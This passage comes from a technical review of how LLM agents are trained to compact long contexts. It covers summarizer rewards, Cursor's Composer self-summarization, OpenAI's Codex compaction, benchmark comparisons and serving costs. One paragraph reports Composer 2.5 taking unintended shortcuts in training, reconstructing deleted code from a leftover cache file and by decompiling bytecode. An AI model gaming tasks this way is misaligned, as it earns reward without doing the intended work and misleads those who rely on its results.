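Learning to write short summaries does not explain the gains. The reward includes a penalty for running into the length limit. When Cao and Xie trained a smaller summarizer with only that penalty, accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition fell from 55.3 to 48.1 per cent. Training with the full reward instead raised it to 59.3 per cent.

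These tasks have no tools or files. Each grade depends on at most the next 1,024 tokens, so a fact that an agent needs several hours later would rarely affect the grade.

### Training a separate summarizer

A separate summarizer can also work with an agent that can't be retrained, such as a commercial model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoMem*, trained such a summarizer with an even shorter test, the agent's next action. They recorded what a coding agent did with its full history, then gave the agent a summary and its last few turns instead. The closer the agent's new action was to the recorded one, the higher the summarizer's reward. The agent doesn't have to carry out the new action, so training needs only recorded runs.

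They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with a 4B summarizer and three agents. GLM-4.7 solved 69.0 per cent of the problems with its full history, 62.7 with trained summaries, 59.4 with only its recent turns and 58.3 with untrained summaries. The ranking was the same for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which scored 57.2, 51.0, 46.6 and 42.2, so both agents did worse with untrained summaries than with none. The smaller DeepSWE scored 41.0 per cent with trained summaries and 40.4 with its full history, a difference of three problems.

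The main benefit was speed. The summarizer works in the background while the agent keeps working from an older summary and its latest turns. This made the agents about 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast when the server handled 128 problems at once.

*SUMONE* grades a summary without running an agent. Training divides an old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A fixed 9B model then tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible. Another model scores how much of the original the reconstruction recovered and how much was made up. The summary's reward is that score minus a penalty for length. The summarizer has 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 5,000 stretches of history from search and coding agents.

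The developers compared several ways of compacting the context of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Context | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Summaries by the agent itself | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Summaries by the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Summaries by CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Summaries by SUMONE | 0.48 | 0.59 |

CoMem was trained on coding and did well on it, but barely beat the untrained model on search. This suggests that a summarizer trained with one kind of agent may not transfer well to another. But SUMONE was trained on both coding and search, so comparing the two doesn't show that reconstruction transfers better.

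The developers also trained the same 2B summarizer on a model's direct ratings of summary quality. The resulting agent scored 0.41 on search and 0.54 on coding, below SUMONE on both. Li and colleagues' doubts about hand-made measures may therefore also apply to general ratings of quality, and a concrete test of what the summary contains seems to work better.

But a reconstruction reward doesn't account for how useful the lost text is. Recovering an irrelevant search result can earn as much as recovering the error message that explains a bug. The reward may also undervalue facts that come up repeatedly. If the name of the faulty file appears in ten blocks, some of them will probably still be visible during training, so including the name in the summary adds little reward, even though all ten blocks would be gone in real use.

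*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final reward and adds penalties for simple signs of trouble during the task. A 4B manager can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the context before each step of a fixed agent. The manager loses reward if the context gets too long, if its edits have the wrong format, or if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, which may mean the manager removed something useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, the manager also gains reward when the agent's next search finds a document that the benchmark lists as evidence.

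The manager can learn from these signals even when all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, which leaves it nothing to learn from the final reward. But the signals are crude. An agent that checks twice whether a long job has finished isn't doing anything wrong, and few tasks outside a benchmark come with a list of the right documents.

Yi and colleagues trained a manager for each of four agents and tested them on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. For comparison, they trained managers that could only write a summary at each step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length of the context after free editing.

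| Agent | Full history | Summaries only | Free editing | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |

A trained manager that could edit freely improved all four agents, but an untrained manager with the same freedom lowered the average score from 24.2 to 22.0 per cent. Both kinds of trained manager had the same rewards, so the results do not show how much the early signals contributed.

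### Is the full history the right standard?

In these experiments, managers learned to keep more text for agents that did better than the others with their full history. Yi and colleagues conclude that each agent has a length beyond which extra history harms its reasoning more than the details help. Only four agents were tested, but none scored best with its full history. With it, Kimi-K2 often got stuck in loops, and on average 42.6 per cent of its tool calls in a task were repeats. A summarizer that learned to preserve an agent's full-history behaviour perfectly would also preserve such loops.

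The worse of two summaries can even get the better distortion score. Suppose an agent would repeat a failed search 70 per cent of the time with its full history, but only 10 per cent of the time with a summary that clearly states the search found nothing. That summary improves the agent's behaviour, but its KL divergence is 0.79. A summary that left the agent as likely to repeat the search as before would score zero.

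RECAP keeps the final reward for this reason. If agents succeed more often when they avoid the loop, the final reward favours the clearer summary, and it usually outweighs the distortion term, which has a small weight. The teacher also improves during training because it is the same model given more text. CoMem has neither safeguard, since its agent is fixed and its only target is that agent's past actions. This may be one reason its two stronger agents stayed below their full-history scores. Cao and Xie limit the problem by learning only from short contexts. SUMONE rewards a faithful record of the history, including any wrong conclusions in it, rather than copying the agent's actions.

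The final reward cannot always correct the teacher, however. If all eight attempts at a task fail because of the same loop, the final reward has no effect, and the distortion signal alone trains the agent to keep behaving as it did. RECAP reduced this risk by favouring training problems that the model solved only some of the time. Preserving the model's current behaviour is unlikely to help on a task that is still too hard for it.

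## How do commercial coding agents train for compaction?

Many coding tools now summarize long sessions automatically. Evidence that a model was trained for this has to come from what developers disclose, because a harness can prompt any model for a summary, and ReSum's tests showed that untrained agents can benefit too. Cursor has described its training method in some detail. OpenAI has said only that it trained a model to work across compactions. The CompactionRL paper reports that its method was used to train GLM-5.2, a commercial model from Z.ai.

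### Cursor's self-summarization

Cursor makes a coding tool and trains its own Composer models for it. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The research described here predates the purchase.

Cursor calls its method self-summarization and first used it in Composer 1.5. Cassano and Rush describe a loop much like SUPO's:

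1. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request for a summary.
3. The model gets some scratch space to think about what to keep, and then writes the summary.
4. Composer carries on from a new context that contains the summary and some saved state, including its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The saved state presumably allows the summary to be somewhat less complete, since a task the agent omits from the summary is not lost. The count of earlier summaries serves the same purpose as the turn count in MEM1.

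Composer also goes through this loop in training, so a rollout can be a chain of several contexts linked by summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote in the chain, including the summaries, as in SUPO.

### Half the error from compaction

In March 2026, Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned prompted-compaction baseline. The baseline's instruction was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its compacted contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's instruction was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens.

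They tested both approaches on hard software tasks, triggering compaction at 40,000 tokens in one test and 80,000 in the other. Self-summarization did better in both tests and, in their words, "consistently reduces the error from compaction by 50%".

They don't define that phrase, but it most naturally means the loss in score that compaction causes. Suppose an agent solves 60 per cent of the tasks when its history is left alone and 50 per cent with prompted compaction. Compaction then lowers the score by 10 points, and halving that loss would bring the score to 55 per cent. If "error" meant all failed tasks, halving it would bring the score to 75 per cent, well above the agent's score without compaction, so that reading is possible but much less likely.

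With a 40,000-token trigger, a 5,000-token summary fills an eighth of the context before the agent does any new work, while a 1,000-token summary fills a fortieth. The shorter summary leaves about 11 per cent more room for work before the next compaction. Self-summarization also reuses the KV cache. The model has already processed the conversation when the summary request arrives, so it only has to process the request, whereas a separate summarizer would first have to process the whole history.

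The source of the improvement is less clear. Composer was trained both to write its short summaries and to work from them, so it may have been less used to the baseline's long, structured summaries, if it had to work from those too. In CompactionRL's experiments, most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came without any training on the summaries' own tokens. Cassano and Rush describe no comparison of that kind, so Composer's lead could come from better summaries, practice at using them, or both.

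The tasks also come from CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and the company that built the model chose both the tasks and the baseline. Cursor has sensible reasons for using its own tasks, which come from its engineers' real coding sessions and which models are unlikely to have seen in training. They are also larger than those in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart, and the median request is only 390 characters long.

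Cassano and Rush also describe a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task in which the agent had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated MIPS processor, given the game's source code and a script that simulates the processor. An early research version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, at one point reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. That summary recorded that the simulator used non-standard system call numbers, that the agent had rewritten parts of the script, and that the game still crashed before drawing a frame. It also listed what to investigate next. According to Cassano and Rush, several powerful models fail this task. A single success doesn't show how often Composer would solve it, or whether it would have failed with prompted compaction.

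### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more training details. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first trained it further on a large body of code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then in sequences of up to 256,000. Triggers of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens would therefore make such a model summarize more often than its context length requires.

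The next stage was reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions that used the same harness and tools as the product. Using the same setup matters for compaction because an agent that learns to work with one kind of context may do worse with another, as ReSum's experiments suggested.

The algorithm compares several rollouts of each task, as GRPO does, but does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, but half get a reward of 1.00 and the other half get 0.99 because they took slightly longer. The unscaled advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.005, would turn them into +1 and −1. Training would then penalize the summaries in the slower rollouts as strongly as if those rollouts had failed.

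The team also removed GRPO's adjustment for rollout length because it biases training, so tokens in long responses no longer count for less than tokens in short ones.

Rewards can differ among successful rollouts because Composer's reward is not a pure outcome reward. It includes terms for coding style and communication, penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished, and a penalty for effort:

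$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ measures effort as a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the rollout, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve's shape. The penalty rises more and more slowly as effort increases, since its slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With the illustrative values $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a little extra effort adds ten times as much penalty at the start of a rollout as it does at $x = 99$. The penalty is meant to make the model quick on easy tasks without discouraging long work on hard ones.

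The penalty probably affects summaries too. If an incomplete summary forces the agent to reopen three files, the extra calls lower the reward even when the agent succeeds, which should push training towards more complete summaries. But the effect is weakest in long rollouts, where the penalty curve is flattest and summaries matter most. The penalty may also help explain why Composer's summaries are short, if summary tokens count towards $x$.

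### Rollouts that run too long

Even with summaries, some rollouts reach the maximum length before the agent finishes. SUPO excludes these rollouts from the update. When they were included, its agent learned to avoid summaries. Cursor's team chose to include them because excluding them had shown no benefit in its small experiments and mixed results in earlier studies of models without compaction. In one of those studies, excluding long rollouts made the model's output grow too quickly.

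The two groups' findings are compatible. SUPO allowed only two summaries per search question, so its agent could easily run out of room. Composer often summarizes several times on hard tasks, and the team notes that this makes overlong rollouts less common. If few rollouts are cut off, how training treats them matters less.

Another problem is that a coding rollout can take so long that the model has changed by the time it ends. Cursor's system can load new weights in the middle of a rollout, which keeps the later tokens closer to the current model. One version of the model may therefore write a summary and a slightly newer version may continue from it. The team also never trains on the same task twice and keeps the delay between updates short.

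The table shows the scores of successive models in Cursor's harness, in per cent.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's score on CursorBench was close to the 63.9 per cent of GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time. But the table is weak evidence of how much self-summarization helped. Composer 1.5, which introduced it, scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. Composer 2 gained another 17.1 points even though Composer 1.5 already had self-summarization, so much of the progress must have come from other changes, such as the new training on code and more reinforcement learning.

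### What changed in Composer 2.5

Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from the same base model as Composer 2 but on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes a new way to deal with noise in the final reward. A single bad tool call among hundreds barely affects that reward, so the model learns little from the mistake.

The new method corrects a mistake at the turn where it happened. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, training inserts a hint at that turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and calculates the model's output probabilities with the hint in context. It then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only. The final reward still applies to the whole rollout.

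Cursor's method closely resembles how RECAP teaches later actions, except that it uses a short piece of advice where RECAP uses the deleted history. It could in principle also improve summaries, with a hint such as "include the path of the file you changed". But Cursor describes using it for tool calls, coding style and communication, and doesn't mention summaries.

The announcement doesn't mention self-summarization either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Composer 2.5 as following the published recipe for Composer 2 with some updates. Cursor therefore probably trained Composer 2.5 with self-summarization too, but this is an inference.

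Cursor reported that the model took unintended shortcuts in some of the additional tasks, including ones where it had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. When a shortcut like this earns the reward, training also reinforces any summary in the same rollout, including one that passes the shortcut on to the next context.

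It is not known what SpaceX has done with the method since then. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* describes a model that the two companies trained together, and Grok Build still uses Cursor's harness. Neither fact shows that the companies carried self-summarization over to the Grok models, though doing so would be natural. Grok Build's terminal tool also runs models from Anthropic and Google, so a model can work in a harness it wasn't trained in.

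### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI was early to announce a model trained for compaction. Its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) calls the model OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". When a session in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, approaches its context limit, the model automatically compacts the session and continues, as many times as the task requires. OpenAI reports that the model could work over millions of tokens in one task and that it worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

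"Natively trained" presumably means that the model practised continuing from compacted contexts. It could have learned this from a final reward, from examples of good compactions, or from both. OpenAI doesn't say which, or whether training rewarded the compacted text itself. It also doesn't say what that text contains, how long it is, or how many compactions a training rollout could include.

The announcement gives benchmark scores with compaction turned on. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 58.1 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7 and 52.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex. But the newer model also ran at a higher reasoning setting and had other new training, so the gains can't be credited to compaction.

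OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) also reports cybersecurity tests in which the model could use up to ten context windows. OpenAI allowed this many because the commands involved can produce long logs that quickly fill a window. The model passed two simulated attacks that GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 had all failed. OpenAI says the model's ability to keep working across windows was one of the main reasons for its better results.

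Outside testers found less benefit from compaction. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and sabotage, tested compaction on the tasks where it was most likely to matter, those on which at least one earlier attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Compaction improved performance slightly overall but worsened it in some settings. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had access to the model for two weeks and found that a harness with compaction did not perform significantly better than its usual one.

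Irregular, a security company, had little time to experiment with compaction. It found the model about as good as GPT-5 at cyberattacks or slightly worse, solving 9 of 17 medium-difficulty challenges where GPT-5 had solved 11. The contrast with OpenAI's own cybersecurity results is consistent with the extra context windows having helped in OpenAI's tests, but the two sets of tests used different challenges. The model may also have done better in a harness like the one it trained with. All of these results are for a model that is now a year old.

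OpenAI has since said little more about how it trains for compaction. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (December 2025) credits compaction with further improvements on long tasks in GPT-5.2-Codex but does not describe the training method.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with an alternative to repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. In Codex, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result it didn't write down. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

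This is close to the designs of ACM and Memex(RL). OpenAI may well have trained Astra to use the feature, since GPT-5.5 rarely used ACM's tools unprompted. But the announcement describes what Astra can do in Codex and doesn't say that OpenAI trained it to do so.

### Z.ai's GLM-5.2

Li and colleagues state that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, used CompactionRL in the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of which are active for each token. Three of the five researchers did the work as interns at Z.ai.

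The paper's experiments use GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which are much smaller than GLM-5.2, and don't compare GLM-5.2 with and without the method. The paper therefore shows that Z.ai thought the method worth using in a large model, but not how much it helped. The gains in the smaller models may not carry over to GLM-5.2, because a stronger model might already write better summaries.

CompactionRL uses a critic, whereas earlier GLM models learned with GRPO, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article on GLM-5.2. Li and colleagues argue that compaction worsens a practical problem with GRPO, which can't calculate an advantage until every rollout in the group has finished. If seven rollouts take ten minutes each, while the eighth summarizes its history three times and takes forty, the first seven sit unused for half an hour, and the model may have changed in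 the meantime. With a critic, CompactionRL needs only one rollout per task, so training can use each rollout as soon as it ends.

Li and colleagues also tested the alternative on GLM-4.5-Air, using their own implementation of SUPO. The model solved 59.8 per cent of their 200 SWE-bench Verified problems before training, 61.8 per cent after training with SUPO and 66.4 per cent after training with CompactionRL. The difference between the two methods, about nine problems, supports using a critic, but CompactionRL also differs from SUPO in other ways, including its correction for distance.

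Z.ai still trained GLM-5.2 for compaction, even though the model can read up to a million tokens, five times as many as GLM-5. Compaction may make training less expensive, since it allows long rollouts without equally long contexts. Li and colleagues don't report the context window that Z.ai used in GLM-5.2's own reinforcement learning.

Z.ai seems to have kept the approach for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the company applied the same method to a larger and more varied set of tasks, still training on one rollout at a time and splitting long rollouts into compacted segments. On the *GLM-5.3* model page, Z.ai says that the base model is the same as GLM-5.2's and that every improvement, including a 50 per cent gain on its in-house coding benchmark, came from later training. The additional tasks could account for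 most of that gain.

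## Does trained compression match a longer context window?

An alternative to trained compaction is to give the same model a longer window and train it with its full history in context. Sun and colleagues found that their folding agent scored higher than a long-window agent trained this way, and Li and colleagues found the same for CompactionRL. In a similar test in *RECAP*, the RECAP agent scored lower than the long-window agent.

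In the table, the total budget is the most text an agent could process in one attempt across all its windows. Window sizes and budgets are in thousands of tokens (K), and scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | Largest window | Total budget | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | FoldGRPO, folding | 32K | 327K | 62.0 | 58.0 | – |
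| Seed-OSS-36B | GRPO, full history | 327K | 327K | 54.0 | 57.4 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | CompactionRL | 80K | 320K | – | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | PPO, full history | 160K | 160K | – | 64.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RECAP | 32K | 128K | 62.8 | 51.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO, full history | 128K | 128K | 63.8 | 55.5 | – |

Only agents based on the same model can be compared, because the papers use different harnesses and test questions. The search scores come from 150 questions, and the GLM-4.5-Air coding scores come from 200 of the 500 problems. CompactionRL's 26.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench averages three test runs, while the 24.5 per cent given earlier averages two.

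### Why do the results differ?

CompactionRL's agent could use twice as many tokens as the long-window agent. Li and colleagues also tested it with only one compaction, which cut its budget to the same 160,000 tokens. It then solved 65.3 per cent of the coding problems, and its lead shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 1.3, which is fewer than three problems. With a 32,000-token window and a budget of 128,000 tokens, it solved 63.0 per cent, one point less than the long-window agent.

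In Sun and colleagues' test, the folding agent made far more tool calls than the long-window agent on the same budget. It made 96.5 calls per coding task, compared with 55.4, and 19.2 per search question, compared with 10.2. A tool result in the search test is normally at most about 5,000 tokens, so ten calls bring in roughly 50,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the long window. Unless its own reasoning was very long, the long-window agent usually stopped searching with plenty of room left. The folding agent's lead on search may therefore come more from continuing to search than from its memory.

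The long-window agent also trained without FoldGRPO's penalty for failed tool calls, which could have helped any agent.

The next table shows how many points each short-window agent scored above (+) or below (−) the long-window agent based on the same model. The first column compares the agents before training. The other two compare trained agents, first using GRPO with only the final reward, and then using the paper's full method. For CompactionRL, the GRPO column shows Li and colleagues' own run of SUPO, and the long-window agent was trained with PPO.

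| | Untrained | GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, BrowseComp-Plus | −5.8 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Folding, SWE-bench Verified | −6.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| RECAP, BrowseComp-Plus | −8.5 | −5.6 | −1.0 |
| RECAP, SWE-bench Verified | −4.0 | −8.7 | −4.4 |
| CompactionRL, SWE-bench Verified | +0.3 | −2.2 | +2.4 |
| CompactionRL, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +4.1 |

With GRPO alone, the short-window agent scored below the long-window agent in five of the six comparisons. In RECAP's coding test, GRPO widened the gap, raising the long-window agent's score by 5.7 points and the short-window agent's by only 1.0. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't automatically make up for a short window, and the full methods' extra training signals seem to matter.

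RECAP's coding agent may also have run short of tokens. It made an average of 145.6 tool calls per problem, which leaves less than 900 tokens per call in a budget of 128,000. Compaction uses up part of that budget, because every new window starts with the task, the summary and the latest turn. The search agent averaged 19.9 calls per question, with results of at most about 4,100 tokens each, so it was less likely to run out. This could explain why the long window helped more with coding, although coding may also depend more on exact details that a summary loses.

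### How large is the sampling error?

A different set of test questions would have given slightly different scores. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the folding agent's 62.0 per cent on 150 search questions, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{150}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4.0 points. For the long-window agent's 54.0 per cent, it is 4.1 points. The standard error of the difference is then

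$$\sqrt{4.0^2 + 4.1^2} \approx 5.7$$

The folding agent's lead of 8.0 points is only 1.4 times its standard error. If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats the agents as if they had answered different questions, when they answered the same ones. The folding agent got 93 right and the long-window agent got 81. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions only one agent got right, which Sun and colleagues don't report. If there were 36 such questions, split 24 to 12, the lead would be two standard errors, which is usually enough to take a difference seriously. If there were 60, the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors.

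The other leads are less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, the folding agent led by three problems out of 500. CompactionRL led by about five problems out of 200 on SWE-bench Verified and by fewer than four tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench. Each score on the 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Li and colleagues give a standard deviation of only 0.7 points for the 66.4 per cent, but that measures how much the score changed when the agent repeated the same 200 problems. It doesn't show how the agent would do on other problems.

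RECAP's coding result has better support. The long-window agent scored 4.4 points higher, or 22 problems out of 500, and each agent's four test runs had a standard deviation of only about one point. Another training run could still produce a different result, but this is the most reliable difference in the first table.

Sun and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that folding "matches or outperforms" agents with the full history. The 2026 abstract of *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* claims only that folding matches them, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

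### Testing an agent in a different window

*RECAP* includes a test of how well agents handle window sizes they didn't train with. The total budget stayed at 128,000 tokens, split into eight windows of 16,000, four of 32,000, two of 64,000 or a single window. On search, the RECAP agent scored between 60 and 63 per cent with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, although it had trained only at 32,000. The agent trained with a 128,000-token window did well at that size but much worse when it had to compact. On coding, the RECAP agent beat it in every setting that required compaction.

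An agent trained with compaction can do worse when it has to work without it. When Li and colleagues gave the CompactionRL agent a single window of 160,000 tokens, its coding score fell from 66.4 to 61.8 per cent. The smaller total number of tokens explains little of this drop, since the agent scored 65.3 per cent with the same total split into two windows of 80,000. It had apparently come to rely on compaction, though it still beat the untrained model by 2.3 points in the long window. Its score on Terminal-Bench also fell, from 26.2 to 24.2 per cent.

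The agent trained with the long window changed less, scoring 64.0 per cent on coding in its own window and 62.8 per cent with compaction. Li and colleagues list the weak transfer to a single window as a limitation of their method. Lu and colleagues' SUPO agent didn't have this problem, scoring almost the same in one 192,000-token window as with two summaries.

An agent that has to work with several window sizes probably needs to train with several.

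### What does a long window cost?

For each token a model writes, it runs a calculation called attention, which covers all the earlier tokens in its context. If an agent goes through 320,000 tokens in a single window, attention covers an average of 160,000 earlier tokens each time. With ten separate windows of 32,000, the average is 16,000, so attention takes a tenth of the computation. The total saving is proportionally smaller because the rest of the model's computation is the same for every token.

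Long contexts also take up memory. The KV cache grows with the context, so a server can handle fewer requests at once. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the combined effect on serving cost for three open models running on H100 graphics processors. Each generated token cost 3.6 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window for GLM-5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen3 Coder Next.

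Sun and colleagues also found that each training step took longer with the 327,000-token window. Their measure of rollout time leaves out the slowest attempts, because the main process stops when 95 per cent of the tasks are done and a separate process finishes the rest. Compaction doesn't always save training time, though, as ReSum's longer training steps show.

### Does compaction lower the bill?

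Compaction saves money only if processing less old text saves more than it costs to write summaries, process the new context and repeat lost work.

Belcak and colleagues tested this with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without further training. The models wrote their own summaries when the context approached a limit. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved and the total cost for all 500 at the providers' list prices.

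| Context limit | Opus 4.5 solved | Opus 4.5 cost | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-5.6 Sol cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0 | $420 | 84.4 | $168 |
| 48K | 73.6 | $380 | 88.8 | $186 |
| 32K | 72.0 | $360 | 85.0 | $184 |
| 24K | 74.8 | $296 | 85.0 | $189 |
| 16K | 68.8 | $313 | 84.6 | $203 |

Compaction made Opus 4.5 up to 30 per cent cheaper but made GPT-5.6 Sol more expensive at every token limit. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 22,000 tokens per problem, compared with 48,000 for Opus 4.5, so compaction could save less on old text. At the 16,000-token limit, compaction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cost for reused text by $22 but added $13 for new input and $44 for output. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, compaction made Opus 4.5 more expensive at every limit, though the model also solved more tasks.

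The paper's headline savings are much larger, 2.2 to 8.8 times for Opus 4.5 on tasks with many steps. They depend on the assumption that a provider serving only short windows would charge less per token, down to a fifth of the list price for a 16,000-token window. These lower prices follow roughly from the measurements on open models, but customers don't pay them now.

The summaries can also be expensive. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with fixed rules. When the context is full, the harness drops tool results of more than 500 characters, shortens the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and keeps the latest turns word for word. It also drops whatever was left from the previous compaction. If the agent needs a lost result, it can repeat the call. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that Kimi K2.6 solved and the cost per task.

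| Window | Prompted summaries | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 32K | 58.4 at $0.24 | 61.4 at $0.24 |
| 16K | 55.5 at $0.26 | 61.4 at $0.19 |
| 8K | 43.0 at $0.60 | 50.0 at $0.25 |

With its full history, the model solved 59.2 per cent at $0.40 per task. The fixed rules with a 16,000-token window did at least as well for about half the price, while summaries in an 8,000-token window cost more than keeping the full history. The standard deviations are between about 1 and 4 points, so the small leads over the full history may be due to chance. Still, trained compaction ought to beat both a long window and simple rules like these, and none of the three training papers includes such rules as a baseline.

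### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test would give a compacting agent and a long-window agent the same training and the same money per task. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they switched off compaction in the trained AutoCompact agent. Its score fell a lot on the smallest budget but by only 1.9 points on the largest. Even the 1.9 points may overstate the benefit of compaction, because without it the agent faces a kind of context it hadn't trained for, as with CompactionRL in the 160,000-token window. When money is not a constraint, keeping the full history probably works about as well as compaction on these problems.

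The savings from compaction can also go toward extra attempts. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, three attempts per task with compacted history scored 10.5 points higher than one attempt with the full history, at 1.9 times the cost. An equal-cost comparison would use about two attempts with the full history, which would also score higher than one.

Small models may save fewer tokens. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a test of a compaction feature built into the Bud agent software, found that agents used the same total number of tokens with and without compaction. Agents with compaction solved more tasks, so they used 13 per cent fewer tokens per solved task. This advantage disappeared when the agents had little time.

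### When might a long window still help?

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts aren't necessary for any of the tasks they tested. Across six multi-step benchmarks, compaction changed Opus 4.5's score by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. When the agents had to compact after every action, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4 per cent. With their full histories, Opus 4.5 scored about the same and GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher. Strong models can evidently work from summaries without further training, though OpenAI may already have trained GPT-5.6 Sol to do so.

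However, most of these tasks would have fitted in a fairly short window. Opus 4.5's median history on SWE-bench Verified was only 32,000 tokens, so with a 48,000-token limit at least half of the attempts ran without compaction. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from up to 15 Wikipedia articles, compaction scored lower than the full history at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

Belcak and colleagues also describe a task that compaction is bound to fail. An agent tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of a particular toss. A summary of limited length can't hold every result, but a long enough window can. They propose saving the full record in a file and letting the agent search it, which requires neither a long window nor a perfect summary. In their tests on long documents, this approach matched or beat reading everything at once on nearly all of the seven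 benchmarks. Some of the gains probably come from the agent's command-line tools, which can search and count more reliably than a model reading hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Few experiments use tasks that would fill a very long window. Sun and colleagues came closest by combining up to 50 questions into one task and giving the full-history agent a window of a million tokens. Folding's advantage grew as they added questions. But the questions were unrelated, so the agent could safely discard its work on one before starting the next. A large software project would be a harder test, because an early decision can affect all later work.

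## What do trained summaries keep, and what goes wrong?

An early decision can guide later work on a large project only if each summary keeps it. An outcome reward encourages this only when losing the decision lowers the score. Few studies have examined what trained summaries contain, and CompactionRL does so in the most detail. Most measurements of specific failures, such as lost instructions, come from prompted rather than trained compaction.

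### Does training make summaries longer?

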